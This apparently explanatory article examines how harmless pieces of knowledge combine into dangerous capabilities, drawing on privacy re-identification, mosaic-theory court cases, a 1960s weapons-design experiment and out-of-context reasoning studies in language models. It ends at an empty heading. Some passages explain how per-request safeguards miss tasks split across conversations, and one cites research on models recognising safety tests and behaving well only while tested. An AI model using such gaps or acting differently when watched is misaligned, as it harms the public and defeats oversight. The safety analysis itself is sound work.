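# Dangerous capabilities assembled from individually harmless knowledge

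## What does it mean for harmless knowledge to add up to a dangerous capability?

A person or a computer system can build some dangerous abilities without any secret knowledge, by combining pieces of knowledge that are each harmless alone. Assembly here means combining separate pieces of knowledge or skill into an ability that none of them gives alone. It has become a concern in AI safety because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous range of text and can relate one part of it to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems can lower the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons by combining and interpreting complex information already on the internet. Many of the safeguards that developers use check one document, request or answer at a time,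 so each check could pass while the ability takes shape.

The claim is easy to confuse with two others. One is that dangerous facts are already openly published. In that case a single page is enough to cause harm, and removing it would help. The other is that users can trick a model into giving an answer its developer has forbidden, which is known as jailbreaking. In that case a reviewer could point to the offending answer. When a dangerous capability is assembled from harmless knowledge, there may be no such page or answer. Assembly and jailbreaking can overlap, since a user who knowingly splits a forbidden task into many innocent-looking questions is doing both.

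### A patient without a name

Privacy research offers an example that predates language models. A person's postcode, sex and birthday can together identify them, even though thousands of people share the postcode, about half the population shares the sex, and many people share the birthday.

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, described how this works with medical records. Most American states collected hospital data that often included each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code, but no name or address. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which included the same three details along with names and addresses. Anyone who matched the two lists could attach a diagnosis to a name. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her own project, Sweeney used this method to find the medical information of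 William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

It works because there are more possible combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date than there are people. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, but its five ZIP codes, two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays give 365,000 combinations. A similar calculation on John D. Cook's blog multiplies 365 days, two sexes and a 78-year lifespan to get 56,940 combinations within a single ZIP code. If birthdays and ages are evenly spread in a ZIP code of 25,000 people, the chance that a given resident's combination is unique is (1 − 1/56,940)^24,999, or about 64%.

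Sweeney's national estimate was higher. From summaries of the 1990 census, she calculated that 87% of Americans, 216 million of 248 million, were probably unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code. Her figure influenced American privacy standards for health information. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap without a detailed account of Sweeney's method, but suspected that part of it came from the 1990 census, which gave ages by ZIP code only from a sample and only in five-year bands. The lower figure is safer to use because Golle described the method in enough detail for others to check it.

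To name someone whose combination of details is unique, somebody still has to find that person on a second list. Sweeney's team later tried this on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a collection of health and genetic profiles. About 579 of the 1,130 profiles they reviewed included all three details. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that the team put names to 241 of those, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names when nicknames and variant first names counted as matches.

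The harm here comes from the combination of details. In Golle's figures, replacing the full date of birth with the year reduces the share of Americans who are unique from 63% to 0.2%. That gives some support to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*. Replying to Sweeney's genome study, the Forum denied there that her work was an indictment of de-identification as such. Somebody who knows which combination matters can make it far less identifying by blurring one detail. But it is hard to know in advance which combinations matter because, as Sweeney pointed out, nobody can in general predict how rare a combination is from how rare its parts are. In one of her sample tables of twelve patients, six are white and five are women, yet only one is a white woman.

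### From information to capability

A piece of information is something a person can state, such as the fact that voter lists are for sale. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, such as matching two tables on the columns they share. A capability is broader than either. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform in specific conditions, and how competently they can do so.

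Even identifying a patient took more than having the two lists. Sweeney had to choose them from all the records in circulation, work out which columns would link them, and do the steps in the right order. She also had to check for errors, because some people share all three details with a neighbour, so a match can identify the wrong person. The voter list also cost a small amount of money. A laboratory project has the same needs on a far larger scale, and also requires equipment, materials and people with practical experience.

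*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together when a forbidden ability requires two others at once. Suppose one agent has access only to a hospital file and another only to a voter list, and that using both records would put a name to a diagnosis, which is forbidden. Neither agent can do this alone, so a reviewer who examines them one at a time will approve both, and the pair can then do it. Three abilities are enough to create the problem, but it cannot arise where each ability depends on just one other. The proof leaves open how often real knowledge combines in this way.

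For privacy, *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) offers a stricter test. Each step must be lawful by itself, removing or changing any one step must prevent the harm, and the whole chain must carry information out of the setting in which the person shared it, with a real effect on that person. This test is helpful, but necessity is a weak condition on a piece of knowledge. Literacy would meet it, since nobody can match two lists without being able to read. In practice, the pieces that matter are those that are both necessary and hard to obtain.

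Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, defines a dangerous capability as a skill that materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. Musheno pictures the harmful outcome as a raised gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. A state or a trained expert starts with many rungs in place, such as staff, money and infrastructure, while a novice starts with few. AI can add rungs by writing code, drawing up plans or troubleshooting failures, but the actor may still lack others needed to reach the gate. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges. The same answer from the same model can therefore carry very different risks, depending on who receives it.

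### Dual-use knowledge, tacit knowledge and uplift

Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that improves chemical synthesis, which may help with making both medicines and toxic substances. But the label can mislead. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the debate over synthetic biology, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) objected to the idea that an outsider can easily take well-meant research and misuse it. They wrote that every stage of a weapons programme, from research to production and testing, requires different people in different teams to cooperate. They also argued that the difference between knowledge for defence and knowledge for weapons becomes clear only in a wider context. If they are right, policies that classify single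 items as safe or dangerous rely on a difference that may not be found in the items themselves.

Marris and colleagues put much weight on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to convey in words. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink considered how much of it AI could supply, using an existing division into kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like the muscle memory of handling a pipette, and Sandbrink expected AI assistants to have little effect on this barrier. Weak tacit knowledge consists of adjustments to a procedure that people could write down but rarely do. Communal tacit knowledge arises where several fields of expertise meet. Sandbrink thought that AI could lower the weak and communal barriers. The communal barrier is very close to the problem of assembling harmless knowledge, because the obstacle is that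 no single person knows all the fields.

Researchers disagree about how high these barriers are. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on bioterrorism, found that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security, because models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. Their evidence includes case studies and dialogues with three models from 2024, so it tells us more about what models can explain than about what a reader can then carry out. Bengio and colleagues cite other experts who still regard equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices.

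Measuring uplift would settle much of this. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook to somebody who already owns and understands it gives no uplift, even if the content is alarming. Researchers have run trials to measure uplift in novices, both on paper and in laboratories.

### How a language model learns and answers

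A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to an input. Developers collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes to improve its performance. After training, the model contains the documents' joint effect on the weights rather than the documents themselves, so it makes sense to ask whether facts from separate documents could combine there.

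The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model good at a particular job or to teach it how to behave. They may also reward answers that people rate highly. If they publish the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it and fine-tune it again.

A user then writes a prompt. The prompt can be a single question or include whole documents, earlier parts of the conversation and search results. The model produces its answer from the prompt and the weights. Some models first write out intermediate reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought. Prompting does not change the weights.

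### Where assembly can happen

Assembly can happen inside the model during training. Suppose one training document gives the birth date, sex and postcode of an unnamed asthma patient, and another document, about local politics, gives the same three details for the mayor. If the model could later answer "asthma" to a question about the mayor's health, without seeing either document again, it would have put together a fact that no document contained. Researchers have used harmless facts to test whether models can draw such inferences.

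The model can also combine the pieces while reasoning over what it is given. A user pastes both lists into the prompt, or the model finds them through a search tool, and the model matches them. Any system that reads the whole prompt can then see the pieces.

The person or team using the answers may also do the assembly. Somebody asks in one conversation what hospital records usually contain and in another how to match two spreadsheets, then buys the voter list and does the rest without the model, so the finished result never reaches it. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over many sessions, gives examples from other fields. A benign-looking login page or a snippet of email-sending code becomes incriminating only alongside the pieces that complement it, which a user may have produced in different sessions.

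AI agents, systems that can use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, make it harder to separate the model's work from the team's. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes the distinctive danger as the possibility that one automated system may combine knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. Still, evidence about one kind of assembly is weak evidence about the others. A model might fail to connect two facts it learned in training but connect them easily when both are in the prompt, and neither result would show whether a novice could act on the answer.

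### What the safeguards examine

Data filtering removes selected documents before a model learns from them. A filter that checked each document for private medical facts about named people would pass both documents about the mayor. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering is difficult partly because whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context. They also report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This is consistent with the idea that dangerous capabilities can be assembled from harmless pieces, since removing a whole subject removes many of the pieces at once.

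A safety classifier is a separate automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new generation that evaluates each response in its full conversational context, whereas the previous one examined a model's outputs in isolation. A lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system uses about 1% extra compute. Evaluating the full context should help when the pieces come together within one conversation. If someone asks two questions in separate conversations, such as those about hospital records and spreadsheets, the system would still evaluate them separately.

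A refusal policy is the set of rules by which the model itself declines a request or answers only part of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its approach. OpenAI had trained models to judge the user's apparent intent and then either comply fully or refuse, so two wordings of the same technical question could get opposite treatment. The newer training method judges the answer instead. It rewards each response with *h* × *s*, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. The model can answer in full, give high-level guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In OpenAI's tests, this improved safety, particularly on dual-use requests. However, models do not choose among these responses reliably,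 and *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) reports that a minor paraphrase can flip their behaviour.

Under its policy on wrongdoing, OpenAI now considers whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. This test is close to Musheno's definition of a dangerous capability, except that it applies to one response at a time. An explanation of how to match two spreadsheets scores well for safety, and it should, because nearly everyone who asks for one has an ordinary reason. It remains unclear how strong the evidence is that harmless knowledge is assembled into dangerous capabilities during training, in a model's reasoning, or by the people who use the model. It is also unclear what safeguards that are applied to documents, requests and answers separately can still do where this happens.

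## What did governments and scientists learn about this before AI?

Governments worried about assembly long before language models existed. American lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that pieces of information that are of little use alone can reveal something important when combined. Officials have relied on it mainly in disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records and lists the grounds on which an agency may refuse.

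### The mosaic theory in court

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985). It concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on controlling human behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1966 and involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. In 1977 John Sims, a lawyer, and Sidney Wolfe, a doctor, asked for the grant proposals, the contracts and the names of everyone involved. The CIA released the proposals and contracts and named the 59 institutions that had consented to be named, but it withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers.

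The Court accepted that an observer who already knew about the project could often identify a researcher from the name of their university, even though a university employs thousands of people. Sweeney did something similar with hospital records. The Court held that the CIA's director could withhold "superficially innocuous information" that might expose an intelligence source. The opinion gives the example of an obscure Eastern European technical journal that anyone can subscribe to. If a foreign government learned that the CIA subscribed, it could make the journal less useful to the agency.

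The justices deferred heavily to the director's judgement, on the ground that he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not. They added that even explaining why an item had to stay secret might reveal something to a foreign agency. People who request records therefore struggle to challenge a refusal, because the agency need not show them the other information that would make an item revealing, and they cannot prove that no such information exists. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but objected that the majority had adopted the CIA's sweeping definition of a source. He noted that the Act has a separate exemption for classified documents, under which courts check that officials classified them properly. Yet Marshall too would have protected material that leads to a confidential source. The justices all accepted that harmless items can give away a secret, but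 disagreed about how far an agency could take that argument.

David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of the mosaic theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. In his abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. In a radio interview that year, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he said the reasoning could extend to almost anything, because people always combine what they learn. His worst example was a case in which the government closed a whole category of deportation hearings to the public after the September 11 attacks, without looking at what any single hearing might reveal.

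By then the government had lost only one freedom of information case in which it used the theory. In that case, a reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that agents need not disclose to the target immediately. The government argued that adversaries could learn from the pattern, but the court did its own analysis and ordered the release. Pozen noted that the government usually wins national security cases anyway, so its record is poor evidence that its mosaic claims were sound. Jaffer (2010) wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

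The FBI apparently tested the theory by giving somebody a pile of released documents and seeing what they could deduce. In a later court opinion, Senior Circuit Judge Williams recalled that William Webster had described the test, called "Operation Mosaic", in 1982, when he was the FBI's director. Gradecki (2016), in a request for the records titled *Operation Mosaic*, wrote that the FBI concluded that innocuous information could be combined to reveal such things as an informant's identity, but never published the details or results. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents. So the one experiment that might have shown how often this happens in practice is of little use as evidence.

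### Classification by compilation

The rules on classified information contain a narrower version of the same idea. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set out a uniform system for classifying and declassifying national security information. Under NASA's regulation implementing that order, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), officials may classify a collection of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items do not. That association or relationship must also meet the order's standards for classification.

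Suppose a family is planning a surprise party. A bakery's records show a cake for Saturday with a name on it, and a village hall's records show that person's sister booked it for the same day. Only the two records together give away the party. If the cake order had mentioned the hall and the surprise, it would have given away the party on its own, and the family would have needed to hide the order itself.

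In practice, officials may mistake the second situation for the first. A guide to classification on the website of the Federation of American Scientists argues that compilations need no separate rule, because when one turns out to be sensitive, the correct response is to recognise that some or all of its items should have been classified from the start. That works if a few items reveal most of the secret, but it would work badly for the party, because hiding every cake order and hall booking would do far more harm than good.

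The rule still requires an official to identify a relationship and say why it is dangerous, rather than just invoke the mosaic theory. But it is of limited use when every item in a compilation is public, because an adversary can compile them again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification of Compilations of Information* advises classifying only information that the government can keep from an adversary.

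### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a private citizen. The magazine argued that the workings of the bomb were no longer secret and that everything in the article was already in the public domain, according to a news report of the time, Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. The government replied, in part, that it could censor information from public sources if drawing that information together made it seriously harmful to the country, as recorded in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

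Judge Warren first tried to avoid a ruling by proposing that a panel of media and science experts help settle which passages to delete, but the magazine's editors and lawyers refused to bargain over press freedom. He then barred publication. He acknowledged that a mistake against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but thought that a mistake against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about the design of atomic weapons is "born secret", as the First Amendment Encyclopedia explains. Under that rule, a design is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, so it hardly matters where the pieces came from.

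Warren thought that the article might help a medium-sized nation develop a bomb faster. He did not believe it would let just anyone build one, because he accepted that this takes a large industrial base and a group of able scientists. In AI safety terms, he was worried about uplift for an actor who already had most of what was needed.

According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the order ended after other newspapers published the information and the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether the government may suppress a combination of public facts. The case is also weak evidence about capability, because both sides argued over what a reader might do with the article and nobody tried to build anything from it. It does show that banning one author from publishing achieves little once other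 people can assemble the same information.

### Three physicists and a library

After France became the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in 1960, analysts began to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any other state that might follow. In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, began an experiment to learn whether such a country could design a weapon without classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

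The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature, Livermore's computers and unclassified technical help, but not classified material. They communicated with their supervising committee in writing because managers feared that an expert's raised eyebrows might give the physicists a hint.

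Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took about three years, or three person-years by the laboratory's count, and ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test of the finished design. The physicists learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

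This is unusually good evidence that people can assemble a dangerous design from public knowledge, because the organisers fixed the conditions in advance and weapons experts judged the result. Still, it was one team, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Some secret information may also have reached them. Their report discusses possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but government reviewers removed the details, so outsiders can't judge how much these mattered.

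The same reviewers removed every reference to the public works that the physicists had read. Anyone could consult those works in a library, but a list of the useful ones would save a reader much of the searching. Part of the physicists' task was working out what to look for. They also began with a large advantage over the scientists of the Second World War, who weren't sure that a bomb was possible.

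The design was also only one part of making a weapon. The experiment's estimates treated producing nuclear material as the major expense. A typical production facility would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and need a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive still regards access to this material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

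### Undiscovered public knowledge

Scientists also saw that combining published knowledge can lead to useful discoveries. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". He argued that two bodies of published research can together imply something that neither contains. If specialists in one field do not read or cite research in the other, the conclusion may go unnoticed for years, even though every premise is in print.

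Swanson's best-known example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten too much. About 2,000 articles had been published on Raynaud's and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, and the two groups were almost entirely separate. Raynaud's research linked the syndrome to blood thickness, platelet clumping, and the way blood vessels react. Fish oil research reported beneficial effects on the same properties. Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had suggested before.

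The reasoning is that fish oil (A) changes certain properties of the blood and vessels (B), and those properties matter in Raynaud's (C), so A may affect C. This inference is weaker than the matching of two lists in Sweeney's work, where a unique match identifies the patient. Fish oil might change the blood too little to affect a patient, or the abnormal blood might be a result of the illness and not a cause. Finding the link also takes a lot of work. Comparing each fish oil article with each Raynaud's article would mean checking 2 million pairs, so the hard part was noticing which properties the two fields had in common.

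In April 1988, researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 people with Raynaud's. Swanson noted in a 1989 follow-up that they had concluded supplements may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasms of the blood vessels. He took this as support for his broader claim that related literatures with no contact between them are potential sources of new knowledge. A trial of 32 people is modest evidence for a treatment, and we can't infer from one success how many equally plausible chains would fail. The trial is much better evidence that assembly can produce a new hypothesis worth testing, since Swanson published the idea before he knew the result.

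### From paper to practice

Swanson and the Livermore physicists both produced their results only on paper. Carrying them out was a separate task, and in weapons programmes that task has often been the harder one. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a nation needs for a nuclear weapon, and very little of it is information that a person could look up. The list includes processing plants, specialists in several fields, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large construction project.

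Some of what remains is tacit knowledge. Frank, the weapons designer who oversaw the Livermore experiment, recalled that people commonly believed after the war that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea into a theory. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that they contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents and computer files.

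In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could to some extent be uninvented, because the practical skills needed to build them could die out even if the documents survived. One of those skills is judgement, since senior colleagues who review a designer's proposals can tell from experience which ones are likely to work. The Livermore physicists worked without such colleagues and still produced a good design, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. But they relied on weapons experts to tell them that it was good, and they never had to make the parts. A real country trying to build its first bomb would have faced both problems alone. Even so, the article lists five countries that had mastered the bomb after the United States, so for a determined state these barriers mean delay and expense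 more than failure.

Biological weapons programmes have a worse record. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) draws on archives and on interviews with scientists from the American and Soviet programmes. She found that development was slow and expensive, and rarely achieved the expected results, however much a programme spent. She attributes this to how the work was organised as well as to individual skill, since much depends on how scientists share their practices and learn from one another. If she is right, a state can have all the documents, employ the people who wrote them, and still fail because its teams don't work together well.

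This evidence has its own limits, because it comes from a small number of secret programmes, partly through the memories of people who took part. A programme that disappointed a superpower's generals might also still have produced something dangerous. The main obstacle differs from the nuclear cases, where it is material, which advice cannot supply. George Mason University (2024) summarises her view that the main obstacle to biological weapons is knowledge, and that even a thorough understanding of civilian biology does not easily turn into expertise with weapons. She argued that AI does not remove this barrier because new tools demand new expertise, though other researchers now dispute that.

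## Can a model work out a fact that was removed from its training data?

If a developer deletes every sentence that states a particular fact, the remaining sentences may still imply it. Swanson inferred a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome from two sets of articles that did not mention it. A language model learns from far more text than Swanson could read, but nobody instructs it to look for such links. Experiments since 2023 have shown that a model can sometimes infer a simple unstated fact from thousands of scattered hints through training alone, and use it to answer new kinds of question. All of these experiments used harmless facts, and most used training data that the researchers built for the purpose. Even then, the models often failed.

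### Acting on a description

Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. The model answers using information from its training that is not in the prompt, without first writing out any reasoning steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a short guide to the field, explains that the reasoning may happen inside the model as it answers or, in some cases, during training. He adds that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model has reasoned or memorised, so they look for examples that it is very unlikely to have memorised.

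*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to define the idea. It grew out of a worry that a model might learn from published papers how a safety test works, recognise the test, and behave well only while it lasts. The researchers tried a toy version by fine-tuning models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then asked how Pangolin would reply to a question in English about the weather. The prompt did not mention German, so the model had to supply that from its training.

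When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on repeated copies of the same descriptions, it got about 0% of the answers right, slightly worse than the 2% it got without fine-tuning. It began to act on the descriptions once the training data included paraphrases, up to 300 for each chatbot. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, so the model had to link one document about the company with another about the chatbot, which it sometimes did. Larger models did better in both model families that Berglund and colleagues tested.

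Here the training data stated the crucial fact outright, so a reviewer could have found the sentence about German and deleted it. To test whether a model can recover a deleted fact, researchers needed a fact that no training document stated.

### Hints without the answer

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) designed such a test in *Connecting the Dots* and named the ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their definition, a latent fact *z* shapes the training documents but does not appear in any of them. One procedure uses *z* to generate the documents, and another uses it to generate test questions. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only if it has learned *z*. The prompt contains no training documents.

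Suppose *z* is the chance that a bent coin lands heads. Each document reports one toss, and the test question asks for *z*. Only a long run of tosses reveals *z*. If *z* were a dangerous fact that a developer had deleted, the documents would be all the remaining training data that hinted at it.

### Five disguised cities

In one experiment, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with code names such as "City 50337". Each training document gave either the distance or the compass direction between a disguised city and another place. The researchers paired each disguised city with 500 known cities, all at least 2,000 km away because closer ones would have made the answer too easy. They wrote ten documents for each pair, with two kinds of question each worded five ways. Another 45 documents per disguised city compared the disguised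 cities with each other and with themselves, bringing the total to 25,225.

One document gave the distance between Santiago and City 50337 as 11,800 km. The places at that distance from Santiago form a circle more than 38,000 km long. The researchers had added a random error of up to 200 km and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, so the city could be anywhere in a band covering about 4% of the Earth's surface. The distance from a second city narrows this to the areas where the two bands cross, and the distance from a third usually leaves only one area. Together the documents identify City 50337 as Paris, but none of them names Paris, and a reviewer who checked them one by one would find only ordinary facts about geography.

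The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with different code names, wording and order in each. When asked for distances to distant cities that had not been in the training data, the models were wrong by 283 km on average, a little less than the distance from Paris to London. The researchers then asked kinds of questions that the fine-tuning had not included. When asked which city a code stood for, with no options to choose from, the models gave the correct name 56% of the time. When asked to pick a common local dish from five options, with the four wrong ones from nearby countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is a two-hop question, because a model has to get from the code to the country and then from the country to its food.

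A model might answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To rule this out, the researchers checked how often the models named each city when asked about any of the codes. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the results with those of models without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently did better than these baselines.

The experiment gave the models some help. Every prompt, in training and in testing, stated that a company had given each city a code, so the models did not have to infer that the codes stood for cities. The researchers also deliberately chose very well-known cities. When they hid Ankara instead, the models identified it as Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. This suggests that a model's existing expectations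 can override the hints. If so, an obscure technical detail would be harder to recover than a famous name.

### Functions, coins and hidden switches

The other four tasks had less to do with knowledge of the world. In one, each document gave a single input and output of a mathematical function with a meaningless name. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, such as *x* + 14, and could work backwards from an output to the input. It also learned functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, which it's less likely to have seen in pre-training. It had more trouble with functions that both multiply and add. Combining functions is closer to assembly than recovering a single function is, and the model was weak at it. When it had to apply one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%, even though the researchers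 had let it practise on other functions.

In the coin task, each training document reported one toss, and the models had to tell whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Even the best statistical method would need at least 122 tosses to do this with 90% accuracy. All the models favored the 80% answer, whichever coin they had trained on. But those trained on the 80% coin favored it more strongly, and the researchers could use this difference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models. The models had picked up evidence spread across over a hundred documents, even though this didn't show in which answer they favored.

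The parity task involved hidden switches, each set to 0 or 1. Each document stated whether the sum of several switches was odd or even. Suppose that A + B is odd, B + C is even, and A + B + C is odd. The last two statements show that A must be 1. Then B must be 0, and so must C. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models gave the correct settings an average probability of 80%, against 50% for guessing.

In all of these tasks, a code name marked the thing to be learned. Real documents would not label a missing fact this way, so the researchers removed the names in the remaining task. They drew each example from one of two functions, without mentioning that there were two or what they were. The models did badly at identifying the correct pair of functions, though better than the baseline.

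### Training, prompting and larger models

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt. Without writing out its reasoning, the model essentially failed on the cities, coins and switches. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks but did worse than the fine-tuned models. The researchers took this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had learned the hidden facts during training, since GPT-3.5 seemed unable to work them out from the prompt.

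The comparison does not show that models generally assemble facts better in training than in a prompt. The researchers chose tasks that would suit fine-tuning and made no special effort to improve the prompts, and the fine-tuned models trained on up to 32,000 relevant documents. The researchers also did not let the models write out their reasoning, which makes a task like identifying Paris from a list of distances harder.

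GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested, although the training settings had been chosen for GPT-3.5. The named functions task was left out because of its cost. On the cities task, GPT-4 also predicted distances more accurately, with the error falling from about 280 km to 180 km. On the other three tasks, it predicted new examples of the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but answered more of the new kinds of question correctly. Its improvement on those tasks seems to have come from making better use of the patterns it had learned.

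Two models from one company are not enough to establish a trend, particularly since OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned them differently. Evans's March 2026 guide lists four papers on inductive out-of-context reasoning, all from 2024 or 2025, but the main figures still come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are old, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

### What changes inside the model

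As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to these activations. If *h* is the original list and *v* is the steering vector, the model continues with *h* + *v*. A suitable *v* can shift the whole answer towards a concept, such as caution.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often does much the same thing. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They then looked at what the addition contributed at 40 points in two pieces of text, one from the training data and one about the Battle of Trafalgar. In both texts, the contributions nearly all lay along the same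 direction. Next, they trained a single vector instead of using LoRA, and added it only where a code name appeared. The model answered the new kinds of question at least as well as it had with LoRA.

They hypothesize that the model already represents Tokyo internally, with links to Japan, its food and so on. Learning to predict distances produces a vector that activates this representation whenever the code name appears, and the existing links then supply the answers. A reader had already suggested something very similar in the comments on the LessWrong post about *Connecting the Dots*, and doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for it.

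This would explain why famous cities worked so well, but the account is incomplete. The vectors that training found for the functions looked very little like the most obvious candidate, which is the difference between the model's activations for the real concept and for its code name. Different training runs also found different vectors. The replication was only partly successful, because Gemma 3 almost entirely failed the city and function tests when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all its layers. Fine-tuning a single layer worked better, probably because the model was then less likely to overfit, or learn its training examples too narrowly. Whether a model makes the inference may therefore depend on technical choices unrelated to the content of the documents.

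If the hypothesis is right, the models in these experiments mostly learned to connect a new name to a concept they already had, which is much less than working out an unfamiliar technique. Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how reassuring this is. One pointed out that models can represent combinations absent from their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. Another worried that a model could use each newly learned pattern to learn the next, until it had patterns far more sophisticated than anything in its training data. The weak results on combining two learned functions give that worry little support so far, but they come from GPT-3.5.

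In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues trained models on simple logical relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then asked about *a* < *c* without repeating the first two. In one method, they trained only the numbers that represent the new names and left the rest of the model unchanged. Performance varied with the complexity of the task.

### False inferences

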